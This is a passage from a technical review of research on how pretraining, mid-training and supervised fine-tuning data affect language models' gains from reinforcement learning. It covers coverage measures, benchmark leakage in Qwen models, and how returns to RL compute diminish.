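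*Post-Training with Policy Gradients* (Mousavi-Hosseini and Erdogdu, 2026) reaches a similar conclusion for methods closer to GRPO. It uses α, the success probability that the base model has at least reached on all but a share ε of tasks. For ε = 5%, α is 0.1 for model A and 0.00000005 for model B. The number of rewards needed to reduce the error to ε grows in proportion to 1/α, and in the worst case exponentially with the length of the answer. The paper also estimates α for Qwen3-8B and its base model on MATH-500. Post-training raised α for most values of ε, but on the hardest problems α was zero for both models.

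With feedback on each step, the model only has to find the next correct token, so the worst case for an answer of 20 tokens with 10 options each falls from the order of 10²⁰ rewards to the order of 200. Foster and colleagues have a comparable result, in which the effort required depends on coverage of single steps. That coverage can be far better than coverage of whole solutions, as in Qu's composition-limited regime.

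Good initial coverage doesn't guarantee a gain from RL either, because training can destroy that coverage. *A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training* (Huang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) measures coverage as the average of 1/p, where p is the model's chance of giving a best possible answer. It gives an example where this average starts at 6 or less, so the base model finds a best answer easily. REINFORCE, the basic method behind GRPO, still makes the best answer exponentially rare before its probability recovers, while the average reward rises throughout. A KL penalty towards the base model doesn't prevent this drop.

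This can happen only when rewards give partial credit, which lets a fairly good answer crowd out the best one, or when several problems compete within one network, as in the crossover studies. It can't happen with one problem and a pass/fail reward, because the average reward then equals the chance of success. Huang and colleagues prove that regularly resetting the reference copy to the current model solves this for linear models, because a strong penalty then keeps each stage of training close to a model that still has coverage. ProRL had already arrived at resets by trial and error.

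### When a better score before RL gives a worse model after it

The largest empirical test compares models after supervised fine-tuning (SFT). Companies often assign SFT and RL to separate teams, and the SFT team tries to deliver the model with the highest score. In *Quagmires in SFT-RL Post-Training*, Kang, Kuchnik and colleagues (2025) tested whether that model is also the best one to start RL from. They fine-tuned hundreds of models based on Llama3-8B, Mistral-NeMo-12B and Qwen3-4B, varying the number of examples, the number of passes through them and the length of the solutions. They then trained the models with GRPO and tested them on seven mathematics benchmarks, using more than a million GPU hours in total.

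A higher score before RL often did not lead to a higher score after it. Eight passes through the same examples gave a better score than two passes after SFT, but a clearly worse one after RL. Training on the shortest solutions raised the SFT score fastest but led to smaller gains from RL. With Qwen3, more SFT passes made the final model worse, although every fine-tuned version started RL with a much higher score than the base model. In one set of Llama models, the SFT score explained 43% of the variation in the results after RL.

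Kang and colleagues then compared three predictors. The table gives the rank correlation between predicted and actual results after RL, where 1 means a perfect ordering.

| What varied between candidates | Model | First-try accuracy | Held-out loss | Pass@64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of examples and passes | Llama3-8B | 0.75 | 0.94 | 0.95 |
| Number of examples and passes | Mistral-NeMo-12B | 0.78 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
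| Choice of examples | Llama3-8B | 0.69 | n/a | 0.94 |
| Choice of examples | Mistral-NeMo-12B | 0.70 | n/a | 0.98 |

They give examples of misleading scores but don't report how many there were. As a rough estimate from the correlations, if the scores are approximately normally distributed, first-try accuracy would pick the wrong one of two candidates 21% to 25% of the time, and pass@64 would 6% to 12% of the time.

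Predicting the models' final scores is harder than predicting how the models rank. Kang and colleagues fitted a line to half of the models and used it to predict the scores of the other half. For Mistral models trained with different numbers of examples and passes over them, held-out loss explained 79% of the variation and pass@64 explained 57%, with large uncertainty on both. When the models differed in which examples they were trained on, pass@64 explained 92% for Llama and 98% for Mistral.

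The loss in these tests is measured on held-out reasoning examples from the fine-tuning data. It rises when a model has seen the same examples too often, which makes it a good warning of overtraining. It can't be used to compare models trained on different data, because a model has a lower loss on text that resembles its own training set. This is why some entries in the table are missing.

This evidence is indirect for a pretraining team. Two of the three starting models had already been post-trained, and none of the tests compares different base models. The tables also leave out Qwen3, whose results after RL barely varied with the fine-tuning. Bansal and colleagues provide the closest evidence on pretraining itself. They applied RL to checkpoints saved during pretraining and found that checkpoints with a higher pass@k before RL generally had a higher pass@k after it.

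*SFT Overtraining Predicts Rank Inversion via Entropy Collapse Under RLVR* (2026) also reports that first-try accuracy can mislead, though not always. For Qwen2.5-Coder-3B, the fine-tuned checkpoint with the highest score was the worst starting point for RL in every repetition, and its best pass@10 during RL was 32.5 points lower than that of a checkpoint with less fine-tuning. For DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B, the checkpoints ranked in the same order before and after RL. The Qwen checkpoints had lost much of the variety in their output, so RL had less to select from.

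Coverage doesn't always predict the gain from RL either. In robotics, *Beyond Validation Loss* (2026) reports that RL worked better from an earlier checkpoint than from the final one, and that the earlier checkpoint had a higher pass@k at large k. But pass@k at large k didn't rank all checkpoints correctly. On some tasks, a much earlier checkpoint with wide coverage and low first-try accuracy did better only after a long RL run. The best starting point therefore depends on how long the team can run RL.

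Loss is better supported as a predictor when the models differ mainly in size and amount of training. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) reports that pretraining loss strongly predicts first-try accuracy after RL in chess. This is compatible with the equal-loss example, because larger models trained for longer on the same data usually improve on easy and hard tasks at the same time, so loss and coverage improve together. They don't when the models differ in data, number of passes or fine-tuning. The same problem arises when comparing loss figures from different companies.

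### Measuring coverage in practice

The coverage profile of a base model trained on web text can't be calculated, because that requires π_D(y|x), the probability that the source of the training data would write a particular answer, and nobody knows this for web text. In distillation, the teacher model supplies these probabilities. The distribution over good answers, which matters more for RL, is also unknown.

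The profile also treats two proofs that differ in a few words as different answers. A model may give each proof a tiny probability and still find a valid one easily. Chen and colleagues suggest a version that scores only the final answer, adding up the probabilities of all the reasoning that leads to it. Pass@k does this automatically, but it also counts some lucky guesses. Qu recommends estimating their share from a random sample.

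Measuring pass@k at large k takes a lot of compute, and no method reliably estimates it from fewer attempts. *What Fixed-Rollout pass@k Evaluations Can Identify* (2026) proves that results from n attempts per problem can't determine pass@k for k above n without further assumptions, however many problems the benchmark contains. The usual assumptions can fail badly. *Efficient Prediction of pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models* (2025) compared extrapolations from small samples with the results of 10,000 attempts. One common method, fitting a straight line on logarithmic axes, often predicted success rates above 100%. Allocating more of the attempts to selected problems and fitting a distribution of difficulty gave better predictions.

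Pass@k at any k also describes only the current model. *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* (2026) warns that it "neither predicts nor bounds" what training can achieve. This is true by definition, and Qu's Gemma model is an example, since RL improved it from a score of zero. Kang and colleagues observed their correlations in mathematics with one RL method, and the correlations could be weaker in other domains or with other methods.

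Agent tasks are the hardest case. A thousand attempts at each of 100 one-hour tasks would take 100,000 hours of agent time for a single checkpoint. Long tasks also magnify small differences in per-step accuracy. An agent that gets each of 100 steps right 95% of the time completes the task in 0.6% of attempts, while an agent with 97% accuracy per step completes it in 4.8%. Ten attempts per task would often show no success for either agent, even though the second would succeed eight times as often during RL.

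Loss isn't a safe replacement. *A Few Teacher Steps Go a Long Way* (2026) describes agents fine-tuned to answer questions that require several searches. In 10 of 11 runs, the loss on held-out data was lowest after the first pass, but the most successful checkpoint always came from the third pass or later. Choosing checkpoints by loss would have lowered first-try accuracy by 2 to 7 points. These scores were measured before RL, so they don't contradict the finding that a rising loss is a sign of trouble later.

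*Teaching Thinking Models to Reason with Tools* (2026) used pass@k and the length of the attempts to choose a starting checkpoint for RL on a 30-billion-parameter model. The team chose the checkpoint after 8 passes of fine-tuning. RL collapsed from the checkpoints after 1 and 16 passes, even though the 16-pass checkpoint had higher first-try accuracy than the 8-pass one. The 16-pass checkpoint also had about five times the mismatch between the probabilities computed during training and those computed when generating answers. Teams have to check for this mismatch separately, because it can ruin an RL run whatever the model's coverage.

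## Which pretraining and mid-training data prepare a model for RL

Researchers who tried to repeat R1-Zero on small open models in early 2025 found that the same RL recipe worked well on Alibaba's Qwen models and poorly on Meta's Llama models of similar size. Something in Qwen's training had probably prepared it for RL, but neither company has published its pretraining data in enough detail to show what. Several groups have therefore trained Llama on additional data until it responds to RL as Qwen does.

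### Checking and backtracking

*Cognitive Behaviors that Enable Self-Improving Reasoners* (Gandhi, Chakravarthy et al., 2025) compared Qwen2.5-3B and Llama-3.2-3B on Countdown, a game of combining numbers to reach a target. For example, given 25, 30, 3 and 4 and a target of 32, one solution is (30 − 25 + 3) × 4. Both models began with similarly low scores and received identical RL training. From around step 30, Qwen's answers became much longer and more accurate. After 250 steps, Qwen solved about 60% of the problems and Llama about 30%.

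Gandhi and colleagues looked for four behaviours in the models' reasoning: verification (checking a result), backtracking (dropping a failing approach and trying another), setting subgoals, and backward chaining (working from the target towards the given numbers). Before any RL, Qwen showed all four more often than Llama. Even the 70-billion-parameter Llama-3.1 rarely backtracked.

Trying several combinations and checking each one would help in Countdown, where a model can recognise a correct answer when it finds one. If each combination has a 10% chance of being right, trying ten instead of one raises the chance of success from 10% to about 65%. Rollouts that search and check therefore earn rewards more often.

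To test whether the behaviours cause the difference, Gandhi and colleagues fine-tuned Llama on Countdown solutions written by Claude 3.5 Sonnet that displayed them, then ran the same RL as before. Llama matched or exceeded Qwen. When the solutions instead contained empty reasoning, or placeholder text of the same length, Llama reached only 30% to 35%, so longer answers alone don't help.

The priming worked just as well when every solution in it was wrong, as long as the solutions showed the right behaviours. Llama seems to have learned a way of searching from them, and RL then reinforced the searches that ended in correct answers. A base model can therefore lack a way of searching, which the kind of skill test Qu proposes could easily miss because it is neither a complete solution nor a single arithmetic step.

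The priming examples were all Countdown problems, so Gandhi and colleagues also tried a more general source. They sampled 200,000 documents from two collections of mathematical web pages and found that verification and backtracking were rare even there. They selected one set of documents that contained the four behaviours and another that mostly didn't, then had a larger Qwen model rewrite both as questions with reasoning and answers. Each rewritten set came to 8.3 million tokens, which is very little by pretraining standards. Llama matched Qwen under RL after continued pretraining on the first set, but improved little after continued pretraining on the second. Because the same model rewrote both sets, Qwen's writing style can't explain the difference.

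This is strong evidence that the behaviours matter for Countdown. But the game consists almost entirely of trying combinations and checking them, and Gandhi and colleagues expect other tasks to depend on other behaviours.

### Making Llama respond to RL

*OctoThinker* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) studied the same two models on ordinary mathematics problems. Under RL, Llama learned to write a final answer first and then repeat itself until it hit the limit of 4,096 tokens. It barely improved, and its score on grade-school problems fell. Wang and colleagues then mid-trained Llama on 20 billion tokens before RL, varying the data.

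The quality of the mathematical web text made a large difference. Training on MegaMath-Web-Pro led to clear gains from RL. Training on FineMath-4plus led to only small gains, and the repetition came back, although the two collections had improved the base model by similar amounts. Replacing a tenth of the web text with short worked solutions gave no further benefit after RL, but long solutions in which the writer reflects and backtracks gave a large benefit.

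The long solutions also made RL unstable. Answers suddenly grew to the length limit, and accuracy dropped. Adding a small amount of ordinary instruction data didn't prevent this. Wang and colleagues solved the problem during RL by using a more explicit prompt and raising the length limit in stages from 2,048 to 8,192 tokens.

In a longer training run, the checkpoints at 70 billion and 100 billion tokens had similar scores before RL, but the later one was better after it. Ordinary tests of the base model did not show the benefit of the last 30 billion tokens.

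The final recipe has two stages. The first trains on 200 billion tokens at a constant learning rate. Nearly three quarters of this is mathematical web text that a language model has cleaned up, and the rest is general web text, code, and questions with answers. The second stage uses 20 billion tokens while the learning rate falls, with 30% worked solutions. Wang and colleagues trained three versions of this stage, using long solutions, short ones or both. These are the results for the 3-billion-parameter model before RL:

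| Model | GSM8K | MATH500 | Average of four benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original Llama-3.2-3B | 30.5% | 7.4% | 10.6% |
| After the first stage | 56.0% | 22.4% | 21.7% |
| Second stage with long solutions | 56.1% | 25.8% | 23.5% |
| Second stage with short solutions | 63.3% | 31.4% | 25.5% |
| Second stage with both | 64.4% | 30.8% | 27.3% |

The version with long solutions had the lowest average of the three before RL, but after RL it reached the level of Qwen2.5-3B and finished slightly ahead of the other two, mainly on harder problems. This resembles the reversals that Kang and colleagues found after supervised fine-tuning, but it didn't hold for the 1-billion-parameter model, where the version with long solutions did slightly worse.

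Mid-training can make Llama respond to RL, but the recipe doesn't show what Qwen had that Llama lacked. Many of the long solutions came from stronger reasoning models, including DeepSeek's, so part of the gain comes from distillation. Some of the data also came from collections built around GSM8K and MATH, which resemble the tests. Wang and colleagues found that this resemblance strongly affected results after RL.

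### Reasoning data early or late

Both of these studies added data to a finished base model, whereas *Front-Loading Reasoning* (Akter, Prabhumoye and colleagues, 2025) tested whether reasoning data should go into pretraining from the start. The team, mostly from Nvidia, trained four models with 8 billion parameters from scratch on a trillion tokens each. One was trained only on a general corpus. For the other three, 20% of the tokens were questions with worked answers, drawn from a large and varied collection, a small collection of carefully selected long solutions, or both. All four then had supervised fine-tuning, and the model trained only on the general corpus and the one trained on both collections also had RL.

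| Reasoning data in pretraining | After pretraining | After fine-tuning | After RL |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 52.7% | 26.6% | 37.9% |
| Small, high quality | 55.0% | 37.3% | not tested |
| Large, varied | 64.1% | 46.7% | not tested |
| Both | 64.1% | 51.0% | 56.7% |

The benchmarks differ between columns, so scores can be compared only within a column. The final gap of almost 19 points is very large for models of the same size. On AIME 2024, the scores were 45% and 12%.

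Variety in the data mattered more than quality during pretraining, while quality mattered more during fine-tuning. Models that had already seen reasoning data averaged 45.0% after fine-tuning on the small, high-quality collection and 31.5% after fine-tuning on the large, varied one. Adding the small collection to the large one in pretraining raised scores by about 4 points after fine-tuning, another benefit that did not show up in tests of the base model.

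Akter and colleagues also doubled the fine-tuning data for the model pretrained without reasoning data, to see whether it could catch up. Its average rose from 26.6% to 34.0%, still below the weakest of the other three models. They conclude that later training can't replace reasoning data in pretraining. The experiment doesn't establish this, because they didn't try moving the 200 billion tokens of reasoning data to a later stage. *OctoThinker* tested something closer to that, and the late data worked well.

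The mathematics results don't support the paper's further claim that the advantage grows at every stage, including RL. On the four benchmarks reported both after fine-tuning and after RL, the best model averaged 64.7% before RL and 64.8% after it. The model without reasoning data rose to 46% from either 34% or 43% (the paper reports both figures), so the gap shrank from at least 22 points to 19. Reasoning data in pretraining produced a much better final model, but in this experiment it didn't make RL more effective, at least in mathematics.

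### Random rewards and leaked problems

Another possible explanation for Qwen's response to RL is that its earlier training data contained the test problems. This suspicion grew after Shao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Spurious Rewards*, trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with rewards that contained little or no information about the correct answer. Before this training, the model scored 49.4% on MATH-500.

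| What the reward favoured | Gain on MATH-500 |
|---|---|
| Correct answers | 29.1 points |
| The most common of the model's own 64 answers | 27.1 points |
| A particular wrong answer | 24.1 points |
| Half of all answers, chosen at random | 21.4 points |
| Any answer inside the required box | 13.8 points |

Random rewards produced nearly three quarters of the gain that correct rewards did. On Llama and on OLMo 2, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, random and wrong rewards mostly left the score unchanged or lowered it.

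Shao and colleagues attribute part of this to what they call code reasoning. Qwen2.5-Math wrote Python programs in 65% of its answers, although it couldn't run them. Answers with code were right 60.9% of the time, compared with 28.0% for the rest. RL raised the share of answers with code to more than 90%, even with useless rewards, much as one format took over in *Echo Chamber*. But the switch to code can't account for the whole gain. If every answer had used code with the same accuracy as before, the score would have risen about 11 points, to 60.9%, whereas RL with random rewards raised it 21 points.

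The revised version of *Spurious Rewards* attributes the effect of random rewards to clipping, the rule that limits how far one round of updates can change a token's probability. Random rewards push a token's probability up as often as down. Clipping blocks further upward pushes once the probability has risen by 20%, and further downward pushes once it has fallen by 20%, so a token that has moved too far either way tends to come back. But a token that already has a probability of 0.85 cannot rise by 20%, so clipping corrects only its falls, and on average it becomes more likely. Random rewards therefore strengthen the model's existing strong preferences, which helps if those preferences are usually right.

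In *Reasoning or Memorization?*, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tested whether the preferences included memorized answers. They gave each model the first 60% of a problem's text and counted how often the model completed the rest word for word.

| Benchmark | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 54.6% | 21.2% | 3.8% |
| AMC | 42.2% | 33.7% | 0% |
| AIME 2024 | 20.0% | 13.3% | 0% |
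| AIME 2025 | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Minerva | 0.4% | 0.4% | 0% |
| LiveMathBench (May 2025) | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Qwen2.5-Math-7B also correctly answered 53.6% of the MATH-500 problems when given only 60% of each question. On LiveMathBench, whose problems appeared after Qwen's release, it correctly answered 2%. This pattern is hard to explain unless the training data contained leaked problems.

Leakage and clipping are compatible explanations, since a memorized answer consists of tokens with very high probability. Other papers differ on how much each matters. *Exploration vs Exploitation*, a 2025 re-examination of clipping and random rewards, holds that clipped updates under random rewards mainly change how varied the outputs are. It notes that none of its training sets appear among Qwen2.5-Math's listed sources, but that doesn't rule out copies of the same problems elsewhere on the web. *Spurious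 Rewards Paradox* (2026) locates layers of the network that seem to activate memorized answers, but it treats every question that became correct after RL as leaked, which assumes much of what the experiment should establish.

Weak baselines also inflate the gains. Wu, Zhang and colleagues found that Qwen's base models score much lower when the prompt uses a chat format they never learned, so some of the gain from RL is just adjustment to the format. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu make a similar criticism of several RL papers, and argue that an RL model should at least beat its own base model when the base model is given a few worked examples in the prompt. Karan and Du's results also suggest that baselines are weak, since lowering the sampling temperature alone raised this Qwen model's score on MATH-500 to 69%, close to its score after RL with random rewards.

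### What survives on clean problems

Wu, Zhang and colleagues then ran RL on problems that can't have leaked. A program generated random arithmetic expressions with up to 20 steps, and the model had to give the value. The answers often have many decimals, so an exact match is very rare and a pass/fail reward would give almost no signal. They used a graded reward instead,

r = 1 − 0.5 × min(|a − b|, 1) − 0.5 × min(|a − b| / (|b| + ε), 1),

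where a is the model's answer, b the correct one and ε a small constant that prevents division by zero. An exact answer earns 1. An answer of 101 when the correct value is 100 earns about 0.5, because the absolute error is large and the relative error is small.

With this reward, Qwen2.5-Math-7B improved steadily on expressions of 5 and 10 steps. Random rewards made training unstable and produced little or no improvement, and rewarding wrong answers quickly ruined the model. Shao and colleagues found a similar pattern on AIME 2025, which postdates all their models. Correct rewards had a clear advantage, and the other rewards changed the score by between −0.4 and 4.5 points.

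Qwen also kept its advantage over Llama on the new expressions. With correct rewards, Qwen's average reward rose above the best of 16 attempts by the model before RL. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct improved but did not reach that level. Better preparation and leaked problems are therefore both real, and they explain different results. Leakage is the most likely reason why random rewards worked so well on MATH-500. It can't explain why Llama did better after training on one set of rewritten web pages than on another, or why training on wrong Countdown solutions helped it.

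Claims that depend on Qwen's scores on MATH-500 or AMC, including *OctoThinker*'s comparison with Qwen, deserve less trust. Leaked problems may also have inflated the coverage of Qwen base models in the crossover studies, since a memorized solution counts as a success. The crossover on Minerva is more reliable because Qwen could complete almost none of those problems. The programming results are also more reliable.

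### Mid-training designed for later RL

By 2026, developers had begun to judge mid-training by how well the model performed after RL. *PRISM* (2026) tested mid-training on seven base models from four families, with 3 to 24 billion parameters, so its findings don't depend on Qwen or Llama alone. During RL after mid-training, IBM's Granite model gradually learned to solve problems it had failed at first, and the training curves were still rising at the end. General web text in the mid-training mixture helped the models keep their other abilities.

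Bansal and colleagues found that, on the harder MATH problems, direct RL left their model well behind a version that had supervised fine-tuning before RL. Adding another 10 billion tokens, mostly mathematics, to pretraining greatly improved the result of direct RL and narrowed the gap, though part of the improvement may come from training longer. This fits with the synthetic experiments of Zhang and colleagues, in which the gain from RL also depended on what pretraining had covered.

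The data need not come from a stronger model. *Mid-Training with Self-Generated Data* (May 2026) had a model write several correct solutions to each training problem, using different problem-solving approaches described by the mathematician George Pólya. Training on these solutions before RL improved the final results in mathematics, and also in code generation and questions about stories. This fits Krishnamurthy and colleagues' finding that RL is good at choosing between methods a model already has.

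*MidTool* (2026) mid-trained agents on examples of tool use. They learned faster at the start of RL, but models without this mid-training nearly caught up in training reward. The mid-trained models still stayed clearly ahead on three separate tool-use benchmarks after RL, so the reward curve alone would have understated the benefit of mid-training.

Better data has also reduced the compute needed for pretraining. In *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) trained small models with each combination of public data sets and model designs from 2019 to 2025. They estimate that, at 10¹⁹ arithmetic operations of training compute, newer data cut the compute needed to reach a given score by a factor of 12.0, and newer model designs by a factor of 3.7. The two gains were mostly independent. The scores come from ten fairly easy benchmarks. Patel and Han warn that careful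 filtering may matter less for large models, and that the main value of new designs may have been to make much larger training runs possible. They did not test RL, and the data that most improves easy benchmarks isn't necessarily the data that best prepares a model for it.

### Whether more pretraining can hurt

More pretraining can make a model worse after fine-tuning, although the evidence so far suggests that more good data is better. *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune* (Springer, Goyal et al., 2025) fine-tuned checkpoints of OLMo-1B, an open model with about a billion parameters, to follow instructions. The base model kept improving up to 3 trillion tokens, but after fine-tuning, the 3-trillion-token checkpoint scored 2 to 3 points lower than the 2.3-trillion-token one on both instruction following and standard benchmarks.

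Their explanation is that longer pretraining makes the parameters more sensitive to change. When they added random noise of a fixed size to small models, the damage, measured as the rise in pretraining loss, grew steadily with the number of pretraining tokens. Early on, the base model improves faster than the damage grows, so the noised model improves too. Later the damage grows faster, and more pretraining makes the noised model worse. Larger parameter changes, such as those from a higher learning rate in fine-tuning, make this turning point come earlier.

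The effect did not appear in a 7-billion-parameter OLMo model trained on up to 3 trillion tokens, but this is weak evidence about larger runs. OLMo-1B showed the effect at around 2,500 tokens per parameter, while the 7-billion-parameter model reached only about 430. Llama-3-8B, trained on 15 trillion tokens, reached about 1,900 tokens per parameter.

*Can Scale Save Us From Plasticity Loss in Large Language Models?* (2026) studies a related problem, in which a model trained for a long time becomes slower to learn from new data. It finds that this slowdown begins later in larger models, but the delay grows less than proportionally with model size.

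Developers can reduce the damage. *Loss Smoothing for Stable Adaptation Under Distribution Shift* (2026) repeated the OLMo-1B experiment with a gradual change from pretraining data to instruction data, and also with some pretraining data mixed in throughout. Both did less harm to the heavily trained checkpoints than an abrupt switch. In *Weight Decay Improves Language Model Plasticity*, Han, Bordt and colleagues (2026) instead raised weight decay, a standard setting that keeps parameters small, during pretraining. This made models easier to fine-tune, and some models that were worse after pretraining ended up better after fine-tuning.

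None of these experiments used RL, which Springer and colleagues left to future work. RL might do less damage, because it usually changes the parameters in smaller steps. Akter and colleagues, for instance, used a learning rate for RL that was a fifth of their fine-tuning rate. *When RL Fails after SFT* (2026) reports models that RL could hardly improve, but the cause was too much supervised fine-tuning, not too much pretraining.

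The closest direct test, *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*, found that the longer a 1-billion-parameter model was pretrained on mathematical text, the faster it improved during RL and the better it performed afterward. The longest pretraining run used 200 billion tokens, or 200 per parameter, less than a tenth of the amount at which more pretraining began to hurt OLMo-1B.

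## When to start RL and how much compute to give it

More pretraining usually gives RL a better starting point, but it also uses compute that could have gone to RL. Developers normally finish pretraining, then run RL for as long as the budget allows. Experiments from 2025 and 2026 test this practice by starting RL much earlier and by measuring the gain from each additional unit of RL compute.

### RL from unfinished base models

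Bansal and colleagues saved checkpoints throughout the pretraining of their one-billion-parameter model and post-trained each one in three ways: RL alone, SFT alone with one worked solution per problem, and that same SFT followed by RL on the same problems. They also repeated both SFT methods with every solution in the data set, about 23 per problem. Each run continued until it stopped improving, so the comparison shows each method's final performance, regardless of how much compute it used.

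RL helped surprisingly early in pretraining. After 4 billion tokens, the model solved about 2% of GSM8K problems at the first attempt, and direct RL raised this to about 18%. The usual rule for using a fixed pretraining budget efficiently, the Chinchilla rule, is about 20 tokens per parameter, so this model had seen only a fifth of the recommended amount. From 10 billion tokens onwards, direct RL had a higher pass@1 than SFT with one solution per problem and roughly matched SFT followed by RL. The directly trained model had seen no worked solutions to the RL problems, although a fifth of its pretraining data was mathematics.

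The 18% comes from a favourable run. The team ran four random seeds for the early checkpoints and reported the best, according to its project page, *RL Excursions during Pretraining* (2026). Results between 4 and 10 billion tokens depended heavily on the seed. In one pair of runs from the 4-billion-token checkpoint, the training rewards were nearly identical, but one model improved greatly on GSM8K while the other barely improved at pass@1 and got worse at pass@32. RL can therefore work after 4 billion tokens of pretraining, but it only became reliable at about 10 billion.

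Starting RL early also takes a lot of compute. Each RL run on GSM8K-style problems made ten passes through about 80,000 problems, with 32 attempts at each problem per pass, for a total of roughly 26 million attempts. If a problem and its answer average 200 tokens together, that is about 5 billion tokens. Using the earlier figures for compute per token (10 operations per parameter for RL and 6 for pretraining), the run would take as much compute as pretraining on another 8.5 billion tokens. On that assumption, the model that started RL after 4 billion tokens used about twice as much compute for RL as for pretraining.

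### Whether SFT causes the sharpening

The same experiments bear on the dispute between sharpening and expansion. When RL followed SFT, pass@1 rose and pass@32 fell slightly, but both rose when RL started directly from the same checkpoint. Bansal and colleagues conclude that the sharpening effect comes from the SFT before RL. They argue that the model has already been trained on solutions to these problems during SFT, so there are few new ones to find during RL.

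In the final results on GSM8K, direct RL and both routes with one-solution SFT reached about the same pass@32 from the later checkpoints. In the SFT routes, the improvement came before RL began. SFT on all 23 solutions reached a higher pass@8 and pass@32 than direct RL, so varied demonstrations added more coverage than the model's own exploration.

SFT can't be the only cause of sharpening, because Yue and colleagues also found crossovers when RL started directly from Qwen base models. Those models were much stronger, and their pretraining may have included material that resembles SFT data. A test that stops at 32 attempts would also miss crossovers that appear only with more attempts. Still, the result shows that RL can raise pass@32 when the base model is weak on a task, which fits the conditional view.

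The June 2026 version of the study keeps these findings and adds experiments with a larger model and more data. In February, Bansal and colleagues had reported that direct RL improved results on the harder MATH problems by 5 to 10 points but never caught up with SFT. They had tested only the one-billion-parameter model and didn't know whether either change would help. A four-billion-parameter model trained on the same data scored higher before and after RL, but it gained no more from RL. The additional mathematical text described earlier brought direct RL on the smaller model level with one-solution SFT. This revises the earlier finding considerably, because direct RL now seems to have fallen short for lack of preparation rather than because of a general limit on early RL.

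The June version also tests the models on six benchmarks outside mathematics, where SFT lowered the average score by 4 to 8 points and direct RL left it almost unchanged. The team then combined the two methods. At every step, they computed one update from RL and one from SFT, with separate optimisers, and applied the average. This gave the highest pass@32 of any route with one solution per problem and preserved the model's other abilities, but its pass@1 was lower than that of direct RL or SFT. Bansal and colleagues also cite a 2026 finding that several earlier mixed methods had been tested against weak SFT runs, and that correctly implemented SFT followed by RL can match or beat those mixed methods.

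### RL on ordinary text

A more radical option is to make RL part of pretraining. Methods such as Reinforcement Pre-Training and Nvidia's RLP have the model write out reasoning before it predicts the next token of an ordinary text. Bansal and colleagues distinguish these from a method that has the model reason about the next sentence and scores the result against the actual text. Both approaches compute the reward from the text, so developers don't need problems with known answers. The reward can depend on whether the prediction was right or on how much the reasoning raised the probability of the text that followed.

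The drawback is the compute required. Suppose the model makes eight attempts at predicting one token and writes 100 tokens of reasoning each time. Generating these 800 tokens and training on them takes about 6,400 operations per parameter, compared with 6 for ordinary training on one token. To justify the extra compute, the reasoning would have to improve the model as much as ordinary training on about a thousand tokens. That is plausible when the token is in the final line of a derivation, but not when it is the word "the". These methods therefore make most sense on selected text, or late in pretraining, when the model's reasoning is good enough to help.

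### What one reward can teach

Weak base models make RL expensive for a reason that information theory can express. A pass/fail reward on an attempt with success probability p carries on average

H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

bits of information. This is 1 bit at p = 0.5, 0.47 at p = 0.1 and only about 0.011 at p = 0.001, where the trainer already knows that the attempt will almost certainly fail. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel argued along these lines in November 2025. A base model that succeeds once in ten attempts gets about 41 times as much information from each attempt as one that succeeds once in a thousand, so better pretraining makes every rollout worth more. An attempt may also be thousands of tokens long. In pretraining, by contrast, every token of text gives the model something to learn from, and a token with a predicted probability of one tenth carries 3.3 bits.

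For hard problems, the argument agrees with the earlier arithmetic of mixed groups, but the information falls again once p passes 0.5, and at p = 0.99 it is as low as at p = 0.01. A better base model therefore gets more information from each attempt only if the developer has harder problems to give it. A developer with a weak model can also choose easier problems, although these may not teach the skills that the hard ones need. Rewards can also be finer than pass/fail. The number of tests passed out of ten can take 11 values and so carry up to 3.5 bits, which helps explain why partial rewards got learning started on the DELTA puzzles.

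The more basic objection is that bits don't measure usefulness. R1-Zero's 5.3 million attempts gave it at most 5.3 million bits about which answers were right. That is as much information as 1.6 million tokens of text carry at a loss of 2.30, a negligible amount of pretraining data. Yet the run multiplied the model's AIME score by five. Much of the information in ordinary text is unpredictable detail, such as names and word choices, while every bit of the reward concerns whether the model solved the problem. If the base model already contains good ways of reasoning, RL may need very few bits to select them.

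The formula also doesn't determine how to divide attempts among problems. Bansal and colleagues compared groups of 5 attempts per problem with groups of 64. They used an easier set of problems, which the model usually solved at least a quarter of the time, and a hard set, which it solved at most an eighth of the time. Both group sizes ended at similar scores, but small groups reached them with less compute, especially on the hard set. At a success rate of 5%, for instance, 64 attempts on one problem yield 0.96 mixed groups on average, while the same number of attempts in groups of 5 covers about 13 problems and yields 2.9. In *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025) found almost no difference between groups of 8, 16, 24 and 32 when the total number of attempts per step stayed the same.

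### How returns to RL diminish

How long RL should run depends on the shape of its learning curve. Khatri and colleagues, mostly at Meta, spent more than 400,000 GPU-hours (hours of work by one processor) on measuring it. Most of their experiments trained a model with 8 billion parameters on about 53,000 mathematics problems, with 1,000 held back for testing. They describe the success rate R after an amount of compute C as

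R(C) = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid/C)^B).

R₀ is the starting success rate and A is the ceiling that the curve approaches. C_mid is the compute at which the model has made half of its total gain, and B sets how steeply the curve rises. With B = 2, the model has made 20% of the gain at half of C_mid, 90% at three times C_mid and 99% at ten times, after which more RL of the same kind adds almost nothing.

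The formula predicted long runs well. The team fitted it to the first 50,000 GPU-hours of one run, and its predictions stayed close to the actual results up to 100,000. For Llama-4 Scout, a larger model, they extrapolated from 16,000 to 45,000 GPU-hours. Three repetitions of a shorter run gave ceilings within about 2 points of one another. The extrapolations reach only two to three times the compute used for each fit, so they don't show that the formula can predict a run ten times as long.

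When the team changed one part of a basic recipe at a time, computing the model's final layer more precisely, which reduces the mismatch in token probabilities between generation and training, raised the fitted ceiling from 52% to 61%. Replacing DAPO's clipping with a rule that caps a token's weight but still counts the token also raised the ceiling. Larger batches and a longer limit on answers raised it too, but both slowed early progress.

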